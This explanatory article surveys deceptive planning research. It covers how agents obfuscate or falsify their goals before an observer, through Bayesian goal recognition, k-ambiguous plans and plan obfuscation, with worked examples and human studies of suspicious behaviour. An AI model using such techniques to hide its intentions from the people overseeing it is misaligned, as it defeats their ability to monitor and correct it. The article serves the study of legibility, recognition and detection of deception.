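# Planning to mislead: how AI agents hide or falsify their intentions before a human observer

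## An agent, an observer and what the observer believes

Deceptive planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal. An ordinary planner looks for an efficient sequence that reaches the goal. A deceptive planner looks for one that also leaves an observer unsure of the goal or confident in the wrong one. The field developed alongside research with the opposite aim, which is to make robots whose intentions people can read from their movements, and the two use largely the same mathematics.

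Suppose a van is carrying cash to one of several banks while thieves watch the road. If the driver takes the direct route, the thieves can tell early which bank she is heading for and get there first. She could instead stay on roads that would make sense for three of the banks and turn off late, or she could drive straight towards the wrong bank. In both cases she chooses the route by working out what the thieves will conclude from it. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses a similar case, in which a convoy escorts a VIP to one of five destinations and an observer will send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear.

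A footballer's feint works the same way, but it is faster and is seen by both opponents and teammates. The player leans left, the defender follows, and the ball goes right. A teammate who knows the trick may read the lean correctly. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2022) uses the feint to illustrate behaviour that confuses an opponent while signalling to a friend.

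A robot that hides its destination is in the same position as the driver. It must still reach its real goal, there are other places the observer thinks it might be going, and every detour takes extra time or energy. As with the footballer, different watchers can interpret the same movement differently. In the technical literature, whatever acts is called the agent, and whoever or whatever watches is called the observer, which is often another program. The goals that the observer thinks possible are called the candidate goals.

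### Two versions of one planning problem

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Explicability?*, a survey in which Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) set out to sort the field's many overlapping terms. They write a planning problem as a triple, Π = ⟨M, I, G⟩, where M is the domain model, I is the initial state and G is the goal. The domain model specifies the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes.

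Sreedharan and colleagues write the domain model in STRIPS, a standard planning notation that treats a state as the set of facts true in it. For example, the action "drive from the depot to the bridge" requires the fact "van at depot", deletes that fact and adds "van at bridge". Taking action *a* in state *s* gives the state (*s* minus what *a* deletes) plus what *a* adds. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order from the initial state I and ends in a state where the goal G holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

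The observer also has a version of the triple, and any part of it can be wrong. The thieves may think that the van cannot clear a low bridge (an error in the domain model) or that it left the depot empty (an error in the initial state). They hold a set of candidate goals instead of a single goal. The survey treats the limits on their reasoning as a separate part of the model. An observer who expects optimal plans will rule out a bank once the van takes a road that is not on any optimal route there, so a detour can mislead them. An observer who considers every possible plan will keep the bank on the list as long as any route still leads there, however inefficient.

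The agent's estimate of all this is the observer model. The agent can't rely on that model alone to make plans, because the observer may expect things that the agent can't do or could do only with prohibitive effort. It therefore needs two models, its own to find plans it can carry out, and the observer model to predict how the observer will interpret them. The observer model is the less reliable of the two. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* that a policy designed for one account of the observer's reasoning is optimal only if the real observer reasons that way, which they consider unlikely. For example, a naive observer will interpret the same route differently from one who suspects a trick.

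### What the observer sees, and when

The sensor model describes what the observer perceives when the agent acts. It is a function O: A × S → Ω that takes an action and the resulting state and returns an observation token from Ω, the set of things the observer can tell apart. If turning left and turning right produce the same token, the observer cannot distinguish them. The observer's belief state is the set of world states that remain possible given the tokens received so far.

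Sreedharan and colleagues show how much depends on this with the example of an automated truck. Two packages sit at factory A and two at factory B, and the truck will deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. Both observers know the inventories. The friendly one has a barcode database that identifies the factory each package came from, though not the package itself, while the hostile one cannot tell any of the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friendly observer can narrow the six pairs to four. If it loads both from A, the friendly observer can identify the pair, while the hostile observer still cannot rule out any of the six. The truck's planner achieves this without physically concealing anything, by choosing the available load for which the two sensors' readings would differ most.

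What an agent can hide also depends on when the observer sees its actions. Thieves need to know the van's destination before it arrives, while an auditor who reads the van's log the next morning can see where it stopped. Planning researchers call the first setting online and the second offline. Masters and Sardina note that under full observation a deceptive path always becomes truthful in the end, because the observer sees the agent stop at its goal. The agent can only postpone that moment. It can hide its goal from someone who holds the complete record only if the sensor is coarse or noisy, or if the final state satisfies more than one possible goal.

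Online judgements can also reverse. A first move that looks senseless may look sensible three moves later, either because the observer is a limited planner or because she has revised her beliefs about the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues add an intermediate setting in which the observer expects the behaviour to make sense only from step *k* onwards.

### Legibility, explicability and predictability

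Three measures describe how well an observer can make sense of an agent. The 2018 survey and the later book explain all three with a robot that crosses a grid and cannot move backwards.

Legibility is how clearly a robot's behavior reveals its goal. If the grid has three candidate goals, a legible robot's first move already points to one of them, while an illegible robot starts with moves that would suit all three. A plan's score is the number of candidate goals that some plan could reach while producing the observations made so far. A lower score means a more legible plan.

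For explicability, the observer already knows the goal and has expectations about how the robot will get there. She expects it to go straight. But the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so it prefers a longer way round. The observer, who knows nothing of the arm, sees a pointless detour. The score falls as the robot's plan moves away from the nearest plan she would have expected:

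E(π) ∝ −min D(π, π′), taken over the expected plans π′

Here D is a distance between plans, such as the difference in their costs. The robot can raise its score by taking the straight route, or it can tell her about the arm.

Predictability is how easily an observer who knows the goal can foresee the rest of the route. If the goal is two cells ahead and one to the right, three shortest routes lead there. If the robot steps right first, only one of them remains, so the observer can foresee every later move. If it steps ahead first, two remain. The predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of ways to complete the route that the observer considers possible.

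A plan can have one of these properties without another. All three shortest routes in the last example are explicable, but only one becomes predictable at the first step. The detour around the wall is predictable once the robot has begun it, but the observer can still find it odd.

The scores call for some caution as measures of what people understand. Chakraborti and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed assumed perfectly rational observers. A few studies instead learned people's expectations from feedback, but Chakraborti and colleagues object that participants may have labelled the plans they would like to see rather than the plans they would expect.

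### Reversing the objective

Legibility and goal obfuscation both involve an agent, an observer and a number of candidate goals, which goal obfuscation makes as large as possible instead of as small as possible. Plan obfuscation is likewise the opposite of predictability, because it keeps many different completions or routes open. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate plan obfuscation with a robot that has to pick up a medical kit and treat a victim. The observer knows this goal but follows the robot through a coarse GPS signal. Of the two kits available, the robot picks the one it could have reached by several different paths with identical readings. An agent can hide its plan without hiding its goal, as this robot does, and can also hide its goal without hiding its plan.

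The survey adds a category stricter than privacy, called security. An adversary who obtains the planning program can run it with each candidate as the true goal. If only one run reproduces the observations, the adversary has identified the true goal, however ambiguous the original plan looked. A secure planner produces the same observations whichever of the obfuscated goals it is given, so every secure plan is also private.

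Explicability has no opposite in this taxonomy, probably because a plan that only confuses the observer invites closer scrutiny. An agent with something to hide will usually want to look normal.

Cooperative studies mostly gave the observer a full view but let her hold mistaken beliefs about the agent, while adversarial studies mostly restricted her view but assumed that she otherwise shared the agent's model of the world. As of 2018, the survey found no work on obfuscation that explored differences between the observer's model and the agent's beyond sensing and computing power. It also found no active observers, who might climb a hill for a better view or block the road.

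### Hiding the real and showing the false

Obfuscation covers only the van driver's first option, taking a road that suits several banks. For the second, driving toward the wrong bank, planning researchers turned to the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, whose general theory of deception covers how to deceive, without moral judgement. They define deception as the distortion of perceived reality and divide it into dissimulation, which hides something real, and simulation, which shows something false. Simulation here does not mean computer simulation. Each category has three variations, and a deceptive strategy typically combines several of the six.

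Masters and Sardina defined simulation and dissimulation by what the observer believes at each step of a path. Dissimulation occurs when she thinks the real goal no more probable than some other goal. Simulation occurs when she thinks some false goal more probable than the real one. Anything that meets the second condition also meets the first, so in their scheme every deception is dissimulation and some are also simulation. In the convoy case, successful simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, while successful dissimulation leaves his controller with no idea where to send him, though she may still guess right.

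The escort driver in Liu and colleagues' paper only hides his destination. He has three possible destinations in Paris and takes a road that makes roundabout progress towards all of them. When a turn rules out the first, his route still suits the other two. Researchers disagree about whether this is deception. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, regard an ambiguous action as essentially truthful, because the observer rightly believes that the real goal is among the candidates.

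The 2018 survey swaps the two labels. Its discussion of deception and the caption to its illustration both define simulation as hiding the truth and dissimulation as showing the false, and the text credits the distinction to Masters and Sardina. Their paper defines the terms the other way round, as do Liu and colleagues and Price and colleagues. The swap appears to be a slip, since the survey's own table of adversarial concepts lists dissimulation as another name for goal obfuscation. It also affects the survey's maxim that a deceptive plan always obfuscates but may or may not dissimulate, where the last word should be "simulate".

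The pair of strategies is still in use, sometimes under other names. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) calls its two strategies ambiguity and exaggeration. In one demonstration of exaggeration, the false goal moves, and the agent follows it for a while before turning to the real one.

### Who has a use for such agents

Privacy is the mildest of the motives, and Masters and Sardina note that authors who advocate deception sometimes prefer to call it privacy. Price and colleagues expect people to want personal assistants and driving aids to guard information for them, which can mean keeping an onlooker from working out what the user is doing. In security, the aim is to deny an attacker time to prepare, as in the convoy example, and Liu and colleagues also mention defence against cyberattacks.

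A military commander, for example, may have to conceal the purpose of troop movements. Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment by Root and colleagues in which drones scouted a ground route while under surveillance themselves. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender could not tell from watching them which route was intended. Shim and Arkin built robotic squirrels that visited empty food caches whenever a competitor seemed to be looking, and these kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not deceive. Game designers want characters who lie and cheat because they are more believable and more fun to play against.

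Whether anyone should build such agents is a separate moral question. Most of these uses appear in the planning papers as motives, and the tests were more modest. Masters and Sardina computed paths across video-game maps and scored them against a goal-recognition program. Liu and colleagues used a path-planning simulation and had both a program and 69 people estimate where the agent was going.

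## Predicting what the observer will infer

Before an agent can mislead an observer, its designer has to decide how to model the observer's reasoning. The observer's task is goal recognition, which means working out an agent's goal from what it does. A goal-recognition program takes the actions or positions seen so far and returns either a list of the goals that are still possible or a probability for each goal. A deceptive planner runs such a program on actions it has not taken yet to predict what the observer will believe.

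### Ruling goals out or ranking them

The most cautious observer treats every goal the agent can still reach as possible. On an open map, where the agent can get anywhere from anywhere, she can't rule out any goal until the agent stops, so she is hard to mislead but of little use as a guard.

In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner formalised the stricter observer, who expects only optimal plans. She narrows down the possible goals quickly, but a single wasted step can leave her with none. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes an agent that meanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six possible goals. Its path fits no optimal plan for any of them, so the 2009 observer would rule out all six, including the one the agent reaches.

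Their 2010 observer ranks the goals by probability instead. For the first three steps of the same walk, goals A, B and C are tied as the most probable. After seven steps, C and D are the most probable, and by step eleven the true goal, E, alone ranks highest.

What a deceptive agent has to achieve depends on the observer. It only needs to keep several goals reachable to deceive the cautious observer. With the ranking observer, the agent can give itself away even while every goal is still reachable, if one has become far more likely than the rest.

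### Getting probabilities from costs

Ramírez and Geffner start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(G | O) = α P(O | G) P(G)

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave goal G before she saw anything, and α scales the results so that they add up to 1. The difficult term is P(O | G), the probability of seeing the actions O if the agent wants G. They derive it from two costs. One, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions in order. The other, c(G, ¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't. The difference between them, Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O), sets the odds:

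P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

If Δ is large and positive, an agent that wants G has acted much less efficiently than it could have. A negative Δ means that any other behaviour would have been less efficient. Six steps into the meandering walk, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, so C ranks higher. The constant β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to act efficiently.

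An ordinary planner computes both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the domain model that becomes true only once the observed actions have happened in order. They then run the planner twice per goal, once for a plan that ends with the fact true and once for a plan that ends with it false.

They tested the method on six domains, including one in which the observer has to guess which of 20 words an agent is spelling with lettered blocks. With an optimal planner and at least half of the agent's actions visible, the hidden goal was always among the top-ranked goals. With a fast, greedy planner and half the actions visible, it was among them in only 54 per cent of the word problems, although the average time per problem also fell from about 24 minutes to under one. An observer with less computing power may therefore reach a different conclusion, so an agent needs to know which kind of observer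 it is facing. The plans in these tests were optimal or inefficient, but none was designed to mislead.

As its inventors acknowledge, the method also simplifies by considering only the best plan of each kind and ignoring how many there are. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations. Counting plans would make a match with the observations one third as likely as a mismatch, but the formula makes the two equally likely.

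### A shorter formula for paths

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that much of this work is unnecessary for an agent that only moves around a map. It first replaces c(G, ¬O) with the optimal cost of reaching the goal by any route. The result is identical unless every optimal path passes through the observed points. This exception arises when, for example, a passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road and is next seen at Great Portland Street. The 2010 formula then ranks King's Cross above Moorgate and Moorgate above Liverpool Street, because the trip the other way round is longest for the nearest stop. The simpler formula ranks all three equally, and it isn't obvious which ranking is better.

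They then drop the agent's history. The cost of reaching a goal through everything observed is the cost of the journey so far plus the cost of the best route onwards. The first part is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. With s as the start, n as the current position and optc as the cost of an optimal path, what remains is:

Δ(g) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

The lower this number, the more probable the goal. The observer needs only the starting point and the current position, so she can calculate the probabilities for every cell in advance and store them as a heat map. On benchmark maps of rooms, the original formula took between 58 seconds and more than three minutes, while this one took about three seconds and always ranked the same goal first. Masters and Sardina had already used it in 2017 to model the observer that their VIP convoy has to deceive.

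They point out that ignoring the history also has a drawback, since someone who has zigzagged between a dozen airport gates gets the same probabilities as someone who walked straight to the same spot.

### The direct route on a grid

An agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per step. Its true goal is at (4,6), and a decoy is at (−4,6). The observer initially considers the two equally likely to be the goal, and β is 1. Both are 10 steps from the start.

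The agent takes a direct route, walking right to (4,0) and then straight up. At (4,0) the true goal is 6 steps away, so its cost difference is 6 − 10 = −4. The decoy is 14 steps away, so its difference is 14 − 10 = +4. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, turn such differences into probabilities by making each goal's share proportional to e^(−Δ). With β included, so that each share is proportional to e^(−βΔ), the calculation is:

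P(true goal) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.9997

The table follows the agent along the route and repeats the calculation with β = 0.1.

| Agent's position | Δ, true goal | Δ, decoy | P(true goal), β = 1 | P(true goal), β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1,0) | −1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| (2,0) | −2 | +2 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| (4,0) | −4 | +4 | 0.9997 | 0.69 |
| (4,6) | −10 | −2 | 0.9997 | 0.69 |

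When β is 1, a single step to the right largely reveals the agent's goal. The six steps upward reveal nothing more, because each one brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount. An agent that went up first and turned right at the top would travel the same distance, but the observer would still assign each goal a probability of 0.50 after the first six steps. Later sections return to this map for routes that mislead her outright.

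When β is 0.1, the same walk leaves the observer assigning a probability of only 0.69 to the true goal, even when the agent is standing on it, because the formula has no term for the agent having stopped. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) suggest that a low β can represent an observer who struggles to distinguish plans of similar cost. At β = 0 she expects the agent to act at random, and as β approaches infinity she expects only optimal plans.

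A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the costs it multiplies. Masters and Sardina used 0.1 in their 2019 tests, where optimal paths on the room maps cost 372 on average. With that value, a detour of 80 steps has the same effect as a detour of 8 steps here when β is 1.

The observer's prior matters too. If she starts out 99 per cent sure of the decoy, the walk to (4,0) still raises her probability for the true goal to 0.97 when β is 1, but only to 0.02 when β is 0.1.

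Observers who agree on the costs can still arrive at different probabilities. In their 2019 paper, Masters and Sardina replace the plain exponential with e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), which gives 0.982 at (4,0) when β is 1. They also describe a method that uses the ratio of the two costs instead of the difference, and they cite evidence that the ratio matches human reasoning well. Reaching the decoy costs 18 through (4,0) and 10 directly. If each goal's score is its direct cost divided by its cost through the observations, the true goal scores 1 and the decoy 0.56, which gives the true goal a probability of only 0.64. All of these observers rank the true goal first, but they differ in how confident they are, and an agent needs to know that confidence if its plan depends on the observer hesitating.

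### Where the observer model comes from

Most designers assume a model of the observer. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) wrote a planner that chooses actions to reveal its goal quickly to an observer who fits a given stereotype. In tests with three stereotypes, it conveyed its goal faster than planners that only pursued the goal.

How safely a planner can assume what an observer expects depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people expect a moving robot to prefer short paths. People's expectations vary much more for tasks such as assembly or delivery. The observer might not compute costs at all. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats language models as goal recognisers, on the hypothesis that judging whether behaviour fits a goal relies on general knowledge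 of the world and should suit these models better than planning does.

Another approach is to learn the model from people's feedback on a robot's plans. Such a model can capture the limits of human reasoning without anyone specifying them. But Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model trained on a crowd's feedback will help much with one particular person.

Learned recognisers also fall short in tests where the right answer is known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares several with a Bayesian recogniser that already has the correct model of how the agents move. The learned model that separates an agent's beliefs from its desires came closest to the Bayesian one at nearly every stage of the path. But with the whole path visible, it named the right goal only 55.56 per cent of the time, well behind the Bayesian recogniser.

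The agent can also estimate the observer's point of view from its own. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström do this with second-order theory of mind, here the agent's beliefs about what the observer believes about it. They represent the observer's perspective as a function that deletes some of the agent's actions from the record. The agent then runs goal recognition on what is left, as an observer who had missed those actions would.

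### When the model is wrong

Goal recognition normally assumes that the true goal is on the observer's list, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of the task. A deceptive agent must also guess what else is on the list. Suppose the observer on the grid also suspects a goal at (8,0), further along the bottom row. When the agent reaches (4,0), this third goal also has a cost difference of −4, so the true goal's probability is just under 0.50 instead of 0.9997. An agent that didn't know about the third goal would think the observer had worked out its true goal. Wrongly assuming that the decoy is on the list is worse for the agent, because if the observer has never considered the decoy, walking towards it won't make her believe it is the goal.

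The observer may also decide that her list of possible explanations is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues give her an extra hypothesis, that the agent is following some model she hasn't thought of. This hypothesis starts with a low prior and assigns every behaviour the same low probability, so it becomes more probable only when her other explanations fit badly. A detour meant to make two goals look equally likely could therefore make her doubt both.

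Errors about sensors are just as easy to make. An agent that thinks the observer can see only its row will walk right along the bottom of the grid, expecting her estimate to stay at 0.50. If she can also see its column, her estimate will be 0.88 after one step. The agent's model of her can also leave out something she remembers. In an example from Masters and Sardina's 2019 paper, someone loads a gun and later arrives at an airport. An observer who saw both will think an attack more likely than a holiday. An agent that relied on the shorter formula, which uses only the latest sighting, would miss the effect of the gun and badly underestimate her alarm.

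An observer may also be misled by accident if she is wrong about what the agent can do. For example, there might be a wall above the bottom row of the grid, with its only gap at (4,0), that she doesn't know about. An agent that really wants to reach the decoy's position has to walk right to get through the gap. With β at 1, she will give the wrong goal a probability of 0.9997, although the agent took the shortest path open to it and didn't intend to deceive her. If she does know about the wall, she learns nothing about the agent's goal from the same walk, because an agent heading for either goal would have to make it.

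The formulas above suit what Masters, Gallagher and colleagues call keyhole recognition, in which the agent either doesn't know that someone is watching or doesn't change its behaviour because of it. Adversarial recognition, in which the agent tries to obstruct the observer, is much harder because almost any behaviour can turn out to have been part of a trick. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose a recogniser that becomes less confident as the agent's behaviour looks less rational, whether the cause is deceit or confusion. This helps against detours, but the direct route on the grid is rational and so wouldn't lower the recogniser's confidence. A more suspicious observer might reason that an agent with something to hide would never head so openly for its goal, and wrongly conclude that the agent's goal is the decoy.

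An agent could try to anticipate that as well, but the observer could then anticipate the agent's anticipation. Sreedharan and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that the person does not expect the agent to be modelling her. The 2018 survey noted a lack of active observers, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still identifies this as a limitation of all the earlier work it reviews. Observers that intervene or learn between encounters need different planning methods, and recognisers built to resist deception need separate tests.

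### How closely recognisers match people

Much of this research uses a program in place of a human observer, so it matters how closely the program's judgements match a person's. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) had 200 people watch videos of animated agents and judge what the agents were trying to do, with 20 people rating each of the 100 videos. The participants identified the correct goal 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers split them at random into two halves, the halves' average answers correlated at 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such close agreement, despite the errors, suggests that people shared many of their mistakes. An agent trying to predict a human observer would therefore do better with a recogniser that makes the same mistakes. The study's own model, SIMPLE, was the most accurate of the programs compared and the closest to the human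 judgements.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with building blocks. Participants saw an agent carry out an action on the blocks and said which of two finished structures it was trying to build. Predictions from a model called GenEA correlated with people's judgements of goals and actions at 0.88, significantly better than those of simple heuristics or a standard robot-planning approach that combines task and motion planning. For each item, the researchers measured how strongly people preferred the more popular answer, so the model had to match their confidence as well as their choice.

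Masters, Gallagher and colleagues asked instead how people react to an agent that behaves evasively. They assumed that plans which leave a goal recogniser uncertain will also leave a person uncertain, and used cost-based definitions to generate three kinds of behaviour near a dangerous goal. An obfuscating agent keeps the dangerous goal about as probable as another goal, a deceptive agent makes repeated detours towards arbitrary places, and a loitering agent stays within reach of the dangerous goal. Thirty people watched videos of these agents and two efficient ones for comparison, and could press a button to report suspicion, stop the agent or declare it safe.

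The participants found the evasive plans significantly more suspicious than the efficient ones. Obfuscation and deception often delayed their suspicion, even when the agent came close to the dangerous goal, but loitering stayed suspicious for longest. One possible reason is that the obfuscating and deceptive agents always seemed to be heading somewhere. The shorter cost formula does not capture that difference, because it gives the same probabilities whether an agent walks purposefully to a spot or drifts there.

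## Keeping several goals or plans possible

The recognisers in the previous section mostly inferred which goal best fit an agent's position. When the observer's sensors are coarse, the agent can also hide its goal by choosing actions that produce the same readings as actions toward a different goal would. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, call the task of finding such actions controlled observability planning.

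The observer in their framework knows the agent's domain model, its initial state, the candidate goals and the sensor model. She doesn't know which goal is the true one, and she can't see the agent's actions. The setting is offline, and she is the cautious observer described earlier, who considers every plan that fits the sensor readings, however wasteful.

### Updating the belief

After each reading, the observer works out which states the world could now be in. She takes every state in her current belief, tries every action that is possible there, and keeps the results that would have produced the reading she received:

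b′ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state in b to s′, and O(a, s′) = o }

Here b is the old belief, o is the new reading and b′ is the new belief. The true state is always in b′, because the agent's real action is one of those she tries.

In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples, a gripper moves four blocks that start in a tower, with B on C, C on A, and A on D. The observer can tell from sensors whether the gripper lifted a block from the table ("pickup") or from another block ("unstack"), and whether it set the block down on the table ("putdown") or on another block ("stack"), but not which block it moved. The agent's true goal is to have A on B, and the decoy goals are to have D on C and B on C.

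The shortest plan takes six actions. The gripper moves B to the table, then C, and then puts A on B. An observer who knows the starting tower can tell exactly which block each of the first five readings refers to, because at each point only one block can be lifted off another. The sixth reading, "stack", could mean that A went onto B, C or D. Only A on B matches a candidate goal, so she knows the agent's goal.

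The agent can prevent this with two more actions. After putting A on B, it picks up C and places it on D. The table shows the agent's last three actions alongside two other plans that begin with the same five actions and produce the same eight readings.

| Reading | Agent's plan (A on B) | Possible plan for D on C | Possible plan for B on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack | puts A on B | puts A on B | puts A back on D |
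| pickup | lifts C | lifts D | lifts B |
| stack | puts C on D | puts D on C | puts B on C |

The observer's belief now contains at least one state for each of the three goals, and she can't rule any of them out.

### What makes a plan k-ambiguous

A k-ambiguous plan reaches the true goal and leaves at least k candidate goals possible, counting the true one. If 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals and bₙ is the observer's final belief, the condition is:

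|{G ∈ 𝒢 : some state in bₙ satisfies G}| ≥ k

The eight-action plan above is 3-ambiguous, while the six-action plan is only 1-ambiguous. The name adapts k-anonymity, a standard from database privacy.

Different states in the observer's belief can satisfy different goals. A k-ambiguous plan is therefore equivalent to k plans that produce identical readings, and the agent carries out one of them. The goal also stays hidden while the plan is under way, at least from an observer who considers every plan, because all k plans fit the readings she has partway through. Kulkarni and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Keren, Gal and Karpas, which picks the decoy whose path overlaps longest with the path to the true goal. That method hides the goal only until the paths separate.

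An observer who ranks goals by how many actions the plan would waste is harder to keep uncertain. From the starting tower, getting A on B takes six actions and getting D on C takes eight. B is already on C, so that goal takes none. The eight-action plan therefore wastes two actions if the agent wants A on B, none if it wants D on C, and all eight if it wants B on C. With the formula from the previous section, equal priors and β = 1, the observer gives D on C a probability of 0.88, A on B 0.12 and B on C 0.0003.

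Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, argue that recognisers of this kind can't rank the goals accurately, partly because the agent doesn't limit itself to efficient plans. The ranking in this example is wrong only because the agent wanted A on B. If it had wanted D on C, it could have produced the same readings, and they would have led her to the right answer.

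### How the search works

The planner searches forward from the initial state, updating both the agent's true state and the observer's full belief for each action it considers. A plan succeeds if the true goal holds in the true state and each of k − 1 chosen decoy goals holds in at least one state of the belief. If the planner finds no such plan, it starts again with different decoys. Sreedharan and colleagues add that it can lower k as a last resort.

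To decide which actions to try first, the planner uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far it still has to go. The heuristic adds a distance for the true goal to a distance for the decoys:

h(s) = level(true goal, from s) + level(decoys, from b)

To find a goal's level, the planner builds layers of facts. The first layer contains what is true now, and each later layer adds whatever some action could make true next. The goal's level is the number of steps to the first layer that contains all its facts with no known conflict between them, or infinity if there is no such layer. For each decoy, the planner takes the level from the nearest state in the belief, then uses the largest of these levels.

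At the end of the six-action plan, for example, A is on B, so the first part of the heuristic is 0. Each decoy is still two actions away from some state in the belief, so the second part is 2 and the search continues. The planner always expands the option with the lowest estimate, without counting the actions already used. This makes the search fast but can produce long plans. On the blocks problem, Kulkarni and colleagues' planner added six actions to the shortest plan, although two would have been enough.

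An ordinary planner that reaches the same state by a second route can usually save time by discarding that route, because what it can do next depends only on the state. In controlled observability planning, two routes to the same state can leave the observer with different beliefs, so discarding one may lose the only route that hides the goal. But treating every belief as a separate position is impractical, because each belief is a set of states the observer considers possible, and a world with |S| states has 2^|S| such sets.

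To solve this, Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish positions by a part of the belief that grows with each pass of the search. In the first pass, the planner compares only true states. In the second, it compares pairs of the true state and one other state from the belief, so it can keep two routes to the same true state if the other states differ. Each further pass adds one more state. The planner tracks the full belief throughout, so it can often recognise a solution in an early pass.

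If all the passes run, the search will find a k-ambiguous plan whenever one exists. Kulkarni and colleagues tested a version that ran only the first pass, which they say is enough for most problems. When that version finds no plan, one may still exist.

They also prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the problem's size. This appears to overstate the difficulty of obfuscation. Their proof relies on planning without sensors, where the goal must hold in every state the agent might be in. A k-ambiguous plan needs each decoy to hold in just one state of the belief. A program could therefore look for k matching plans side by side and remember only the current state of each. If the readings are easy to compute, this takes only polynomial memory, as in ordinary planning. The result suits legible plans better, because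 the planner has to check that a goal fails in every state of the belief to rule it out.

### Run times and failures

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the planner on 35 randomly generated problems in three standard domains: 15 with blocks, 10 in which an agent moves crates around a storage depot, and 10 in which a robot carries objects between rooms. In each domain, the observer had a coarse sensor. In the depot, for example, the observer could tell that the agent had used a hoist, but not whether it had lifted or dropped a crate. The problems were small, with 12 to 43 facts and 10 to 96 actions, and the time limit was 30 minutes.

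With k set to 5, the planner took 32 to 56 seconds on average to obfuscate its goal, depending on the domain. In two domains the standard deviation was more than twice the average, so a few problems must have taken much longer than the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues report no unsolved problems for this task. For the opposite task, producing readings that fit at most three goals, the averages ranged from 14 seconds in the depot domain to 383 seconds in the room-to-room robot domain. Kulkarni and colleagues list three blocks problems and one robot problem as unsolvable. The obfuscated plans were longer than the legible ones because they contained what the paper calls "time-wasting" actions.

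A more detailed sensor makes it harder to hide the goal. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the blocks example with a sensor that identifies the block in the gripper, and again asked for a plan that fits three goals. In the published plan, the gripper never touches block D. The observer would know this and could rule out the goal of putting D on C, leaving at most two of the three goals possible.

They also gave a demonstration with a physical robot that adds sugar to a cup while a person watches. The robot is meant to make the person think it might be adding salt. One container on its table is labelled salt, and the other holds sugar but has no label. The robot first asks the person to stir. According to its domain model, this distracts her, so she notices only that it picks up and pours some ingredient. In the legible version, it asks her to pass the labelled sugar. The researchers wrote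 the distraction into the model as a rule, and the demonstration didn't measure what the person noticed or believed.

None of these tests checked whether a person or a separate recogniser could guess the goal from the plans. The ambiguity follows from the definitions, so it is only as reliable as the sensor model.

### Hiding the plan when the goal is known

In plan obfuscation, the agent hides its plan from an observer who already knows its goal. Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan ℓ-diverse if the observer's readings are consistent with at least ℓ plans for that goal, each differing from the others by at least a set distance d. Without the minimum distance, the agent could meet the definition with plans that are almost identical.

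They offer three ways to measure the distance. One compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

distance = 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan)

Another measure compares causal links, which record that one action produced a fact that a later action needed. The last measure compares the states the two plans pass through, step by step.

In the blocks example, only one plan for putting A on B fits the readings that the shortest plan produces, so an observer who knows the goal can reconstruct every action. The planner's ℓ-diverse alternative, with ℓ set to 2, takes eight actions. It moves B to the table, lifts C off A, puts C on B, lifts C again and puts it on the table, and then puts A on B. The readings would have been the same if the gripper had put C back on A instead of on B. Together, the two plans contain nine different actions and share six of them, so the distance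 between the plans is 1 − 6/9, or about 0.33.

This also shows the limits of such measures, since only C's temporary position is hidden from the observer. The action distance counts how many actions differ, regardless of whether the difference matters to her. For an agent with a real secret, such as which of two suppliers it visited, the designer would need a distance that gives that choice more weight.

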